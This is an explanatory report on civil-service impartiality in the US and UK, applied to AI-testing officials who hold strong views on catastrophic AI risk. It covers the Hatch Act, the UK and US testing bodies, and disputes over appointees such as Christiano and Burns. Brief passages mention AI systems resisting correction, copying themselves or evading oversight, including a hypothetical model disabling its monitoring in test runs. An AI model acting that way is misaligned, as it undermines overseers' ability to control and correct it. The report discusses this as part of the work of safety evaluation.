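# Civil-service impartiality and officials who hold strong views on AI risk

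## What is political impartiality, and why do views on AI risk test it?

Political impartiality is the duty of a permanent government employee to serve governments of any party equally well and not to use the office for party ends. The United States and the United Kingdom both expect it of officials hired on merit. These officials keep their jobs when power changes hands, and in return the new leadership can rely on their work. Both governments now employ officials to test advanced artificial intelligence, and some of these officials believe that the technology could kill a great many people or escape human control. That belief is not partisan, but officials who hold it may find it hard to serve every government equally well.

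### Where the duty comes from

For much of the nineteenth century, new American presidents gave federal jobs to their party's supporters, a practice known as the spoils system. In 1881 Charles Guiteau, who thought the Republicans owed him a diplomatic post, shot President James Garfield. Congress responded with the Pendleton Act of 1883, which created a Civil Service Commission, filled some posts by competitive examination and forbade managers to sack people in those posts for refusing to give money or work to a party. The act covered only about a tenth of federal jobs at first. Later presidents extended it, often just before leaving office, which protected their own recruits. Merit hiring did not stop politicians from pressuring people already in post. After reports that supervisors in the Works Progress Administration, a New Deal jobs programme, had pressed workers to back favoured candidates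 in 1938, Congress passed the Hatch Act of 1939, which limits the political activity of federal employees. The U.S. Office of Special Counsel, which interprets and enforces the act, lists three purposes in its *Hatch Act Overview*: nonpartisan administration of federal programmes, protection of employees from political coercion at work, and advancement on merit instead of affiliation.

British patronage could be just as crude. Civil Service World's *Northcote-Trevelyan and the journey to a 'permanent, professional and impartial civil service'* recounts how Sir William Hayter, who handled patronage at the Treasury in the early 1850s, put up two hopeless candidates to compete against the men he favoured. William Gladstone, then chancellor, asked Stafford Northcote and Charles Trevelyan for a remedy. In their 1854 report, they complained that the service attracted "the indolent or incapable"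 (quoted in Willis 2019) and recommended open competition for entry and promotion on merit. The Institute for Government, a British think tank, traces impartiality to the same report, which also held that civil servants should stay out of political roles. A Civil Service Commission followed in 1855, but according to the Civil Service Blog's *Timeless values in an age of change* (2015), competitive examination did not become the main way in until some 15 years after the report. The duty of impartiality rested on convention and the Crown's prerogative powers until Parliament passed the *Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010*. Under that act, the Civil Service Code must require officials to assist the government of the day "whatever its political complexion", and to work with integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality.

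### Which officials owe it

The duty of impartiality falls mainly on career officials, the government employees who are hired on merit and stay when the governing party changes. Elected leaders also appoint people of their own, who are not expected to serve the other side.

Political appointees in the United States fill roughly 4,000 posts and leave with the president who chose them, if not before. Sean Cairncross is a recent case in AI policy. He was a longtime Republican National Committee official, worked for the committee again in the 2024 campaign, and then became national cyber director after Senate confirmation. According to *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*, a Wall Street Journal report of November 2026 published in the Hindustan Times, he had been one of the faces of the administration's AI strategy, and Trump removed him for lack of credentials. His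 party work did not bar him from the job, just as a Democrat's would not have under a Democratic president.

The nearest British equivalent is the special adviser. Special advisers are legally civil servants, but a minister personally chooses each of them and they leave when the minister does. The 2010 act exempts them from the duties of objectivity and impartiality and requires the government to publish a separate code for them.

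Outside experts on fixed terms fit neither category. A 2024 advert from the UK's AI Safety Institute offered technical posts of 12 to 24 months, by loan or secondment, labelled "not fair and open". This is the civil service's term for a temporary post that a department may fill without the open competition that the merit rule normally requires. People in such posts can move quickly between industry, government and research institutions. Jade Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she became the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. In *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced that she would step back from those full-time roles, advise the government as the institute's vice-chair, and take a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

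| Kind of official | Must serve any government? | Main rules on party politics |
|---|---|---|
| US career official | Yes | Hatch Act, with a stricter version for "further restricted" employees such as career senior executives |
| US political appointee | No | Hatch Act, with more room on duty for some Senate-confirmed appointees and White House staff |
| UK career official | Yes, by statute | Civil Service Code |
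| UK special adviser | No, serves the minister and the government of the day | Civil Service Code without objectivity and impartiality, plus a separate code |
| US outside expert | Yes, while in post | Hatch Act in full for a term employee; only during government work for some part-time advisers; as a rule not at all for a guest researcher whom the government does not employ |
| UK outside expert | Yes, while in post | Civil Service Code for anyone with a civil service appointment; for a secondee, normally through the secondment agreement |

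Conflict-of-interest rules apply to all of these categories, so an appointee or part-time adviser who owns shares in an AI company has a conflict just as a career official does.

### Three demands in one word

Impartiality combines three duties that people often treat as one. An official should serve any elected government equally, keep the office out of party politics, and judge evidence on its merits. An official can meet one of these duties without meeting the others.

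Suppose a scientist who tests AI models tells every minister what that minister hopes to hear. She exaggerates an alarming result under a government that worries about AI, and hides it under one that wants faster adoption. She serves both governments with the same diligence, but she is dishonest about the evidence.

A second official never mentions a party, gives no money to candidates and stays away from rallies. When a new government tells him to stop work on one kind of test and start on another, he neglects the new project for a year because he thinks the old one mattered more. He has stayed neutral between parties but failed to give the new government equal service.

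A third official writes sound test reports, whatever the results. But she also uses her government email account to invite colleagues to a fundraiser for a candidate for Congress, and so uses her office to help a political party.

The law treats these demands unevenly. Britain's 2010 act lists objectivity and impartiality as separate values, so an official can breach one without breaching the other. In the United States, the Hatch Act deals with party neutrality, while most of officials' duties about evidence come from agency policies on scientific integrity and the norms of their professions.

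### Catastrophic AI risk and the people who work on it

Catastrophic AI risk is the possibility that advanced AI causes mass death or an irreversible loss of human control. Discussion usually focuses on two routes. People might use AI to make a biological weapon or to cripple the systems that a society depends on. Or AI systems might pursue ends that nobody intended and resist correction, which specialists call loss of control. Biased hiring software and lost jobs may be far more certain harms, but they fall outside the definition because a society can survive and correct them. The definition also does not specify how likely the event is, so a person who puts the chance at one in a million and a person who puts it at one in three are talking about the same event.

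The safety community is made up of researchers, funders and groups whose work centres on reducing this risk. Its members work in AI companies, universities and nonprofits such as METR, which measures the length and difficulty of the tasks AI systems can complete by themselves. Many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that took shape around Oxford about 2010. Its followers use evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. Some members of the safety community also accept longtermism, the view that improving the very long-run future is among the most important moral tasks of the present. Longtermists consider human extinction far worse than the deaths alone, because it would also prevent all later generations from existing.

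These groups are distinct, though easy to confuse. Many effective altruists spend their money on malaria nets, and the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio came to their public warnings about AI through careers in research, not through the movement. People can also fear a catastrophe without being longtermists, since mass death among people now alive is reason enough. But the movement does have links to government. 80,000 Hours, a careers service with roots in effective altruism, has a page titled *UK Government, AI Security Institute* that lists jobs at the British testing body and links to the service's article on preventing an AI-related catastrophe.

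### The two testing bodies

That body, the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), began in 2023 under a Conservative government as the AI Safety Institute. Its founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, gave its aim as minimising "surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. A Labour government renamed it in February 2025 and, according to techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025), strengthened its focus on security. It moved to the Cabinet Office when the government broke up its parent department, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). UK AISI tests leading models before and after release, studies how to control systems that may not behave as their makers intend, and briefs ministers and allied governments. It has £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, according to its *About* page.

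The American counterpart, which this report calls the US testing centre, is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It started as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that "censorship and regulations" had passed as national security, according to MeriTalk, a news outlet on government technology. By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). According to NIST's page of the same name, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and evaluates what their models can do, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It also assesses foreign systems and represents American interests against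 what the page calls burdensome regulation abroad. That last task is a policy goal, which a later administration could lawfully reverse.

DualChem, a test that Scale AI built with the centre, gives an idea of the daily work. It asks a model 600 chemistry questions, each with a legitimate use and a possible harmful one, to see how much the model would help a novice and whether its safeguards hold. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale reported that the models it tested, about 30 in all, mostly answered even when they had identified a question as dual-use.

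Few people can design tests like this, and most of them do not start out in government. Companies train the models and know best how they work. Safety nonprofits were asking whether a model could copy itself or evade oversight when hardly any public body was. According to its *Careers* page, Britain's AI Security Institute exists because technical expertise is needed at the heart of government. That expertise is expensive. The institute's *Expression of Interest* advert puts the top salary at £145,000, nearly half of which is a special technical allowance. In the United States, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, from December 2025, offered federal jobs, guest researcher arrangements and collaborations with nonprofits.

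This kind of recruitment brings in people with convictions, and sometimes seeks them out. On its careers page, UK AISI asks for "mission-first owners" and promises direct influence on how the world governs frontier AI, while its job advert refers applicants to the Civil Service Code. For some posts, the conviction and the duties overlap almost completely. In January 2024 the institute advertised for someone to lead a team evaluating the precursors of "extreme harms from loss of control", in a notice carried by Wired-GOV.

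### An evaluator who says 10%

Imagine a career model evaluator at either body. She designs tests, runs them on new models and writes up the results for the officials who decide what to do. She won her post on merit and intends to stay when the government changes. When asked in private, she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 10%.

Her figure would not be unusual in her field. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, more than a third gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Her figure is a judgment rather than a measurement, since she combined test results with arguments about systems that do not yet exist and guesses about how companies and governments will behave.

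An official who sees a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe may find it harder to serve every government equally well. If the catastrophe killed everyone, that chance would amount to roughly 800 million expected deaths in a world of just over eight billion people. Officials often carry out policies they think are mistaken, on tariffs or school inspections for example, and console themselves that a later government can undo the damage. She has no such consolation if the danger is an irreversible loss of control. An order to drop her AI tests may look to her like an order to make those deaths more likely, which increases the temptation to stall or leak.

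Party neutrality is easier for her as long as the parties do not divide over AI. If one party campaigns on tighter AI rules, a sentence she has used for years in technical talks may start to sound partisan, even though her views have not changed.

Her handling of evidence is harder to assess. Suppose a model tries to disable its monitoring in three out of a hundred test runs. She may see this as an early warning, while a colleague who thinks the idea of catastrophe is absurd may see it as noise. Both started with a strong view, and his is no more neutral than hers, even though he is less worried. It is reasonable to expect both of them to decide beforehand what would count as a warning, report the three runs in full, and let others check their interpretation.

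Political leaders can also put pressure on the evidence. In October 2026 CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US testing centre to the White House. The next month AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* cited two former officials who said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally, and noted that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Critics told AP that the findings might be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others thought being close to the president could help the centre, which could use the attention because its budget is $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

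## What happened when people from the safety community were hired into US agencies?

Worries about the evidence from the US testing centre concern its staff's views as well as the White House. In the centre's first months, scientists at its parent agency reportedly feared that a new colleague would bring too much conviction about AI catastrophe to the work.

### The reported revolt over Paul Christiano

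In March 2024, the technology news site VentureBeat reported that staff and scientists at NIST had threatened to resign over the expected appointment of the researcher Paul Christiano to an important post at what was then the US AI Safety Institute. Employees feared that his ties to effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. The post was "non-political", but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had reportedly chosen him directly. One source said the department had rushed his hiring and that no one had known about it until that day.

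The evidence for this was thin. VentureBeat relied on "at least two sources with direct knowledge of the situation", who asked for anonymity. It did not say that they worked at NIST, although a reporter might leave that out to protect them. It also did not say how many staff had threatened to leave, so its wording could describe two people or fifty. Raimondo, Christiano and the institute's director, Elizabeth Kelly, had not replied to its questions when it published.

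Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy group, defended Christiano's appointment. He told VentureBeat that President Biden's executive order on AI had given NIST work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers, for which Christiano was "extremely qualified". On X he wrote that hiring quickly deserved celebration because the order's deadlines required it. But he also sympathised with the staff, because NIST had always done methodical measurement and now had to evaluate what he called hypothetical risks. If the appointment drove away NIST's best scientists, he hoped Raimondo would reconsider it.

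She went ahead and named Christiano head of AI safety in April 2024, along with four other new leaders, according to FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership*. He had run OpenAI's language model alignment team, which worked on getting models to behave as people intend, and then founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. His NIST profile, *Paul Christiano (Fed)*, described the job as designing and running tests of leading models, focusing on capabilities that matter for national security.

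Some scientists may well have been angry enough to talk about resigning, but it is unclear whether any did. VentureBeat reported threats to resign but named nobody who had left. FedScoop's coverage of the appointment mentioned no departures, and an Ars Technica article, reposted in Slashdot's *Feds Appoint 'AI Doomer' To Run US AI Safety Institute*, still treated the staff opposition as rumour.

### Beliefs, associations, process and qualifications

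The complaints about Christiano are easy to run together, and only some of them concern impartiality.

His beliefs drew the most attention. In a podcast the year before, he had put the chance that AI would end in doom at 50/50, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Critics feared that hiring an "AI doomer" would encourage unscientific thinking at NIST. This is an objection about impartiality, because it concerns the duty to judge evidence on its merits. But it holds only if his belief changes how he designs or reports tests, and nobody could have shown that in March 2024 because he had not started the job.

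Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told Ars Technica that the underlying problem was that Biden's executive order had directed NIST "to worry about these fantasy scenarios". Even if she is right about the science, she is objecting to the president's policy. An official who works on the problems an executive order assigns is doing what political impartiality requires.

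The objection to Christiano's associations is stronger when money is involved. VentureBeat connected his appointment to a dispute from December 2023, when members of the House Science Committee from both parties complained that NIST had announced no competition for research grants linked to the new institute. One possible recipient was the RAND Corporation, a think tank with its own ties to effective altruism. An official who helps to choose grantees might favour friends or former funders, which would be a failure of impartiality whatever he believed about AI. Conflict-of-interest rules exist for such cases, and he can step aside from the decision. When no such decision is at stake, his membership of a movement is mainly evidence of his beliefs, which critics had already objected to directly.

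A rushed process would have been Raimondo's fault, and staff could have objected to it whatever the candidate thought about AI. If a cabinet secretary picks someone for a nonpolitical post and staff learn of it afterwards, they have some reason to wonder whether he was chosen on merit. This matters indirectly for impartiality, because a later government has less reason to trust an official whom its predecessor chose personally. But federal agencies can lawfully hire quickly when they need scarce skills, and the claim that this hire was secretive came from one anonymous source.

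Doubts about an official's qualifications have nothing to do with impartiality, since an incompetent official can be fair. The doubts about Christiano's qualifications were also weak. He had pioneered reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. He was known for work on AI, not weapons, so Kaushik was probably praising his ability to find out what a model can do.

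Christiano was still head of AI safety in July 2026, well into the second Trump administration, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Transformer also reported that people widely thought the centre had some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. This praise should be treated with slight caution, because Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds a good deal of AI safety work. Critics had considered Christiano too committed to one view of AI, but he kept his job under a government that had taken the word "safety" out of the centre's name. This counts against the idea that he could serve only the administration that hired him. It is weaker evidence about his objectivity, which outsiders could judge only by examining the tests.

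Christiano's newer tie to OpenAI may deserve more scrutiny than his ties to effective altruism did. The OpenAI Foundation has announced that he will join its board and safety committee and be a non-voting observer on the OpenAI company's board. The announcement described his work at the centre in the present tense. If he stays at the centre while holding the OpenAI roles, conflict-of-interest law will limit what he may do there about OpenAI's models.

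### The 2025 layoffs

In February 2025 the institute's experts were at risk of losing their jobs for reasons unrelated to their beliefs. Axios and Bloomberg reported that the new Trump administration was about to dismiss as many as 500 of NIST's roughly 3,400 employees. The targets were people on probation, typically those in their first year, who have less protection against dismissal. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, pointed out that most of the institute's staff fell into this group because the institute was so new, and thought the cut might destroy it.

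The institute was also losing its leaders. Kelly had announced her departure two weeks earlier, and NIST's director had left at the start of the year. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, gave the number of dismissals planned at NIST as 497. Both figures are only for planned dismissals. The institute survived, but neither source gives the number of its staff who lost their jobs.

A cut based on length of service appears neutral, but this one would have most affected the outside experts the government had just recruited, who likely included people from the safety community. An administration could lose most of them at once without objecting to their views.

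### Collin Burns's four days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to direct the centre. Burns had been a researcher at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic, which VentureBeat had listed among the places where effective altruists worked. Anthropic was in a dispute with the administration at the time. It had told the Pentagon that the military could not use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. Burns was out of the post within a week.

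The Washington Post reported that the White House had pushed Burns out. According to MeriTalk's summary of that report, officials asked him to resign after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic. Transformer reported that he held the post for four days. Goldman (2026), in *Trump’s AI policy team came into office opposing everything Biden did*, wrote that unnamed officials had complained to reporters that nobody had told them about the appointment.

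The Commerce Department gave a milder account to the Daily Signal, a conservative news site. Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, reported that Burns was still in onboarding when the department selected Chris Fall instead. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. The site first reported that Burns would leave the centre, then corrected the story.

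These accounts overlap more than they seem to, since a new director can be four days into the job and still filling in forms. They disagree about who made the decision and whether Burns had a post to resign from. They don't directly conflict on the motive, because Commerce gave no reason. A department that had just recruited a director seems unlikely to drop him within days on its own initiative. The Wall Street Journal also reported, in a story the Hindustan Times carried as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, that the White House asked him to resign and that some officials believed the feud with Anthropic was the cause. Pressure from the White House is the likelier explanation, although the evidence for it comes largely from anonymous officials.

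An administration could fairly have worried that Burns, who had just left Anthropic, might go easy on the company or own shares in it, since the centre tests its models. The ordinary remedy would be for him to sell any shares and stay out of decisions about Anthropic for a time, but there is no sign in the reports that anyone discussed this. Christiano, who had once run a team at OpenAI, kept his job, so a past at an AI company did not disqualify people in general. The comparison is imperfect, since he had founded a nonprofit in between, and a director has wider powers than the head of one team. The reported objection was to Anthropic's quarrel with the government, and there is no account of Burns, a member of its technical staff, having any part in it.

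None of these accounts mentions his opinions about catastrophic AI risk either. He seems to have been hurt by the perception that Anthropic was aligned with the Democrats. Kelly had joined the company after leaving the institute, and Goldman suggested that its hiring of former Biden officials may have worsened relations with Trump's technology advisers. A tie to a private employer can therefore come to seem partisan even if the employee has never taken part in party politics.

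The accounts do not make clear whether the directorship was a career post or a political one. If it was political, the president was entitled to choose someone else for almost any reason. If it was a career post, dropping a qualified person over his former employer's politics comes close to what the merit system was meant to prevent.

### Chris Fall's three months

Fall lasted three months, although he had looked like a safer choice. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does technology research. He had no reported ties to the safety community or to Anthropic.

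On 20 July 2026, the Commerce Department confirmed to Axios that Fall was resigning (*Scoop*). A Commerce official said that his appointment had always been temporary and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, had spent several weeks reviewing candidates to replace him. The department did not mention a time limit when it announced in April that Fall would be the centre's next director. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, also reported his resignation, citing two sources. The administration gave no reason, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*.

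The suggestion that Fall was forced out comes from a letter to Lutnick by Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). Khanna first wrote that Fall had resigned, but later in the letter he wrote that, according to public reporting, the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The reporting he cited does not support this claim about Fall. The Transformer article treated Fall as still in charge, and the Wall Street Journal's report did not mention him. The evidence better supports a resignation for unknown reasons.

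Fall had reason to be frustrated. In June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models because of their offensive cyber capabilities, then lifted them two or three weeks later. Fall's office seems to have tested a model days before the controls took effect, but Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on a decision that presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders were fighting over. In July the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme for coordinating reports of software vulnerabilities across agencies, and left the centre out of it. No source links these events to his exit. Still, his case makes it harder to blame the centre's troubles on safety-minded recruits, since the job was also hard to keep for someone who was not one.

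### Who decides what the centre publishes

During this turnover of directors, the centre lost control over its own results. On 5 May 2026 it announced new testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. NIST (2026) explained that under such agreements developers often hand over models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can see what the models can do. White House officials then told the centre to take the announcement down, according to the Wall Street Journal.

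On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that shifted part of the work to other agencies. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of AI models, and let the head of the NSA decide when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. The following week the Journal reported that Sean Cairncross, then national cyber director, and other officials had told the centre to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies implemented the order. The centre's staff continued to test models and brief other agencies.

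Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed report on how a model found flaws in software could help an attacker use the same method. Rivalry also seems to have played a part. People who spoke to the Journal said some officials saw the halt as a bid by Cairncross and his allies for more say over testing, and resented an order that gave a new group work the centre was already doing. Nobody in the Journal's account complained that the centre's staff were biased or alarmist.

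Members of both parties objected to the halt. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science policy director, asking them to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He praised its earlier work on security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. In August Khanna asked Lutnick to justify the halt. He also complained that the centre no longer published findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's AI plan called for it to do this research and publish the results where appropriate.

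The halt does not seem to have been total, although AP described it that way in November. Khanna's letter quotes an assessment that NIST posted in July, in which the centre and UK AISI found that the safeguards on Kimi K3, another Chinese model, did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Unlike a complete halt, partial publication would leave outsiders unable to tell whether a missing report means that nobody ran the test, that the result was dull, or that somebody disliked it.

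The centre's chain of command changed over the same months. Around April, Lutnick invited Kratsios and Cairncross to manage the centre jointly with him, according to a report in The Information that CNA relayed in October. Under the October plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, all three would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Trump removed Cairncross in November. When AP reported the informal arrangement with the White House on 8 November, Raman was still acting director, although Commerce had expected in July to name a permanent director within weeks.

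Presidents may direct executive agencies, and staff who hold back a report on lawful orders do not breach political impartiality. Changing a finding, or releasing only the results that suited the president, would be a breach. Critics quoted by AP feared something similar, but these reports contain no allegation that it has happened. The informality is also a problem because, unlike a written order, an informal request may leave no record of who gave the instruction. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, told AP that officials should explain such decisions in public.

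### Staff objections and White House objections

Employees reportedly objected to Christiano's convictions, while political leaders reportedly objected to Burns's former employer. Neither group is known to have cited anything the man had done in office, which is unsurprising because Christiano had not started the job and Burns had only just begun.

The staff's objection was at least about the work. If they doubted that Christiano would interpret results fairly, the institute could let a sceptical colleague rerun the tests. That might not have satisfied them, but it would have given them a way to check his conclusions. Burns had no comparable way to answer the White House's reported objection. He could have recused himself from testing Anthropic's models, which would have somewhat hampered a centre that tests only a few companies, but he could not change where he had worked or settle Anthropic's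 dispute with the Pentagon.

The political leaders also had much more power than the colleagues. Raimondo made her appointment despite the reported threats, and if anyone did resign over it, the institute carried on without them. Burns was gone in four days. A political leader's distrust of an official can therefore damage impartiality more than colleagues' distrust, even if the colleagues have more reason for it.

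Each objection can be tested by imagining a different appointee. NIST's scientists should have been just as uneasy about a head of safety who was certain that AI posed no serious danger. If they would have welcomed him, they were objecting to the actual appointee's view of AI risk rather than to a lack of objectivity. The equivalent test for the White House is a director from a company on good terms with the president. Such a director would have the same financial and personal ties as Burns, and arguably a stronger temptation to go easy on his old employer, since a favorable result would please the president.

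Few people can test advanced models. If each administration turned away those whose former employer it was fighting, a future president could exclude people from xAI or OpenAI as readily as this one dropped a man from Anthropic. Recruits would then have good reason to expect their jobs to last only as long as the administration that hired them.

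## What does the Hatch Act let a federal employee say and do about AI risk?

The Hatch Act's bans are about elections. The act does not regulate what employees believe, and it leaves them fairly free to argue about policy, even at work. It therefore would not have helped the critics of Christiano or Burns, and none of the reported objections to either man was that he had broken it.

### What counts as political activity

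Most of the Hatch Act's bans depend on the definition of "political activity", which is much narrower than the everyday meaning of "political". *Political Activities of Federal Employees*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), defines it as activity aimed at the success or failure of a political party, a candidate for partisan political office or a partisan political group. Seats in Congress are partisan offices because candidates run for them as Democrats or Republicans. An employee who argues for an AI bill, however heatedly, is not engaging in political activity under this definition, because a bill is not a party, a candidate or a partisan group.

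The evaluator who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% can tell her colleagues so in the office. She can also say that Congress should make companies test their models for loss of control, or that the president's AI policy is reckless. These policy opinions are issue advocacy, which means arguing for or against a policy without supporting or opposing a party, partisan group or candidate. The Hatch Act regulations let employees express opinions on political subjects "privately and publicly".

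Employees may also campaign on questions that are "not specifically identified with a political party", such as a referendum. This wording could make officials nervous if one party took up AI safety as its cause. Even then, the evaluator would keep her general right to voice opinions. Her remarks would count as political activity only if she aimed them at helping or hurting the party, not merely because she agreed with it about AI. A vaguer condition is that employees who take part in public affairs more broadly must not compromise their own integrity or their agency's neutrality.

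### Limits of time, place, title and money

An ordinary employee may not engage in political activity while on duty, in a government building, in a government vehicle, or while wearing anything that identifies the agency. "On duty" means paid working time, wherever the employee spends it. An evaluator who works from home cannot post in support of a Senate candidate during working hours, but she can do so after work. The ban on political activity in government buildings applies even when she is off duty, so she cannot hand out the candidate's leaflets in the office cafeteria on a weekend.

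The ban on using official authority to affect an election applies on and off duty. An employee may not use her official title in political activity, pressure anyone to take part in it, or ask her subordinates to volunteer for a campaign.

A well-meaning employee could most easily break the Hatch Act by fundraising. She may give her own money to a candidate but may not ask others to give, apart from a narrow exemption for some committees of unions and employee organisations. She also may not host a fundraiser at home, but a spouse who does not work for the government may host one, and she may attend.

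A lesser-known rule bars an employee from encouraging or discouraging the political activity of anyone who has a contract, grant or licence pending with her office, or whom the office is investigating. At the US testing centre, the rule would cover a firm bidding to build tests, but it is less clear whether it would cover a developer negotiating a voluntary testing agreement.

Further restricted employees face all these bans and some extra ones, which apply even off duty. The group includes career senior executives throughout the government and nearly everyone at certain agencies, such as the FBI, the CIA and the NSA.

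| Activity | Ordinary employee, such as a NIST evaluator | Further restricted employee, such as an NSA evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Give an opinion on AI policy | Yes | Yes |
| Give money to a candidate or partisan group | Yes, off duty and away from work | Yes, off duty and away from work |
| Ask others for political donations | No, with the narrow exemption above | No |
| Endorse a candidate off duty | Yes, even in the campaign's own advert | Yes, but only independently of the campaign, party or partisan group |
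| Canvass with a campaign or help to run it | Yes, off duty | No |
| Serve as an officer of a party or partisan group | Yes, without personally raising money | No |
| Run for Congress as a party's candidate | No | No |

This distinction matters for AI testing because the executive order of June 2026 gave the NSA, a restricted agency, a share in measuring the cyber abilities of AI models. NIST is not on the list of restricted agencies, so most evaluators at its testing centre are ordinary employees. An evaluator who left for the NSA could run the same tests but would have to give up weekend canvassing.

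The October plan to move three of the centre's officials to the White House could tighten or loosen the Hatch Act's rules for them, depending on which office they joined and who paid them. National Security Council staff face further restrictions, but some staff who are paid from the White House's own budget, and whose duties continue outside normal hours, may engage in political activity even on duty.

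### When an issue becomes a campaign

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) issues advisory opinions on how the Hatch Act applies to particular cases. In 2020 it treated "Black Lives Matter" as a statement about an issue, so employees could display the phrase at work as long as they did not combine it with support for a party or candidate. OSC's *Hatch Act Advisory Opinions* lists this opinion under nonpartisan activity.

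OSC took much the same approach to the war in Gaza. In late 2023, more than 400 Biden administration officials, both political appointees and career employees, anonymously called for a ceasefire in an open letter. Republican senator Marco Rubio asked OSC to investigate whether the letter broke the Hatch Act and suggested that its writers might have coordinated with political groups, according to the politics blog Outside the Beltway. OSC's opinion let employees take sides on the conflict at work but not turn their views into support for a candidate. The blog remarked that this was largely the policy on any topic.

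Rewritten for AI, the distinction would look like this for an employee at her desk:

| Allowed under the Hatch Act | Forbidden as political activity |
|---|---|
| "Congress should make companies test their models for loss of control." | "Vote for Senator Smith, because she'll make companies test their models." |
| "The White House was wrong to stop the centre publishing its assessments." | "The White House stopped us publishing, so we have to flip the House in November." |
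| "AI could kill us all, and the government is doing too little." | "AI could kill us all, and only one party will do anything about it." |

The opinions in each row are nearly the same. The forbidden versions add an election or a party.

An employee can violate the Hatch Act without asking for votes, as OSC's 2018 guidance on "the Resistance" shows (full text in FEDweek). The slogan became popular after the 2016 election among people who opposed President Trump's policies, and at first OSC did not object to it. In March 2018 OSC decided that Trump was a candidate for reelection. That November it told agencies that it would presume "#resist", displayed by itself at work, to be political activity.

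By then Trump had become a candidate, so opposing him could mean opposing his election. Parties and partisan groups had also adopted the "Resistance" slogan. The Democratic National Committee had run a "Resistance Summer", and MoveOn Political Action sold Resistance stickers. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) clarified its guidance a few days later. Employees could still write "#ResistHate" or "#ResistKavanaugh", after the Supreme Court nominee, because those concerned issues. They could also discuss at work whether the president deserved impeachment, but they could not put up a poster demanding it. OSC also said the guidance did not stop whistleblowers from reporting wrongdoing.

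A slogan can also lose its partisan meaning. The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) said in a 2020 opinion that "#resist" was no longer political activity after Election Day, since it could not affect the result. OSC reissued the opinion with its *Hatch Act Advisory Opinion Rescinding Advisory Opinions* (2025). Party slogans do not lose their partisan meaning in this way, because parties continue after elections.

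A "Pause AI" laptop sticker is currently a demand about policy. If a party printed the phrase on its leaflets, or a partisan group sold it on badges during a campaign, OSC could well treat the sticker as it treated "#resist". Employees would then have to remove a sticker that had been lawful for years. They could still say at work that companies should pause AI development, because that sentence would clearly be about policy. Officials therefore have a reason to prefer plain sentences to slogans in an election year.

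### Which AI groups are partisan

An organisation counts as a partisan political group if it is affiliated with a political party or a candidate in a partisan election, exists for a partisan purpose, or engages in partisan political activity.

OSC applied this test to nine environmental groups in a 2020 letter and counted only the Sunrise Movement as partisan. The result shows that a strong position on a divisive subject does not make a group partisan. Sunrise, a youth climate movement, endorses candidates and backed Bernie Sanders for president in the 2020 race.

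A group's tax status gives a first indication of whether it is partisan. OSC can presume that a 501(c)(3) charity is nonpartisan, because the tax code bars it from campaigning for or against candidates. It can presume that a super PAC, which may raise unlimited sums to influence elections, is partisan. A 501(c)(4) group may lobby without limit and do some election work, so its classification depends on what it actually does.

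Whether a group counts as partisan matters less for an ordinary employee, who can campaign with a partisan group in her own time. Even a further restricted employee may join a group like Sunrise, give it money and attend its events, but she may not become an officer, raise funds for it or canvass for a candidate alongside it. She may hand out a thousand leaflets praising a candidate at a shopping centre if she printed them herself, but not if the group did.

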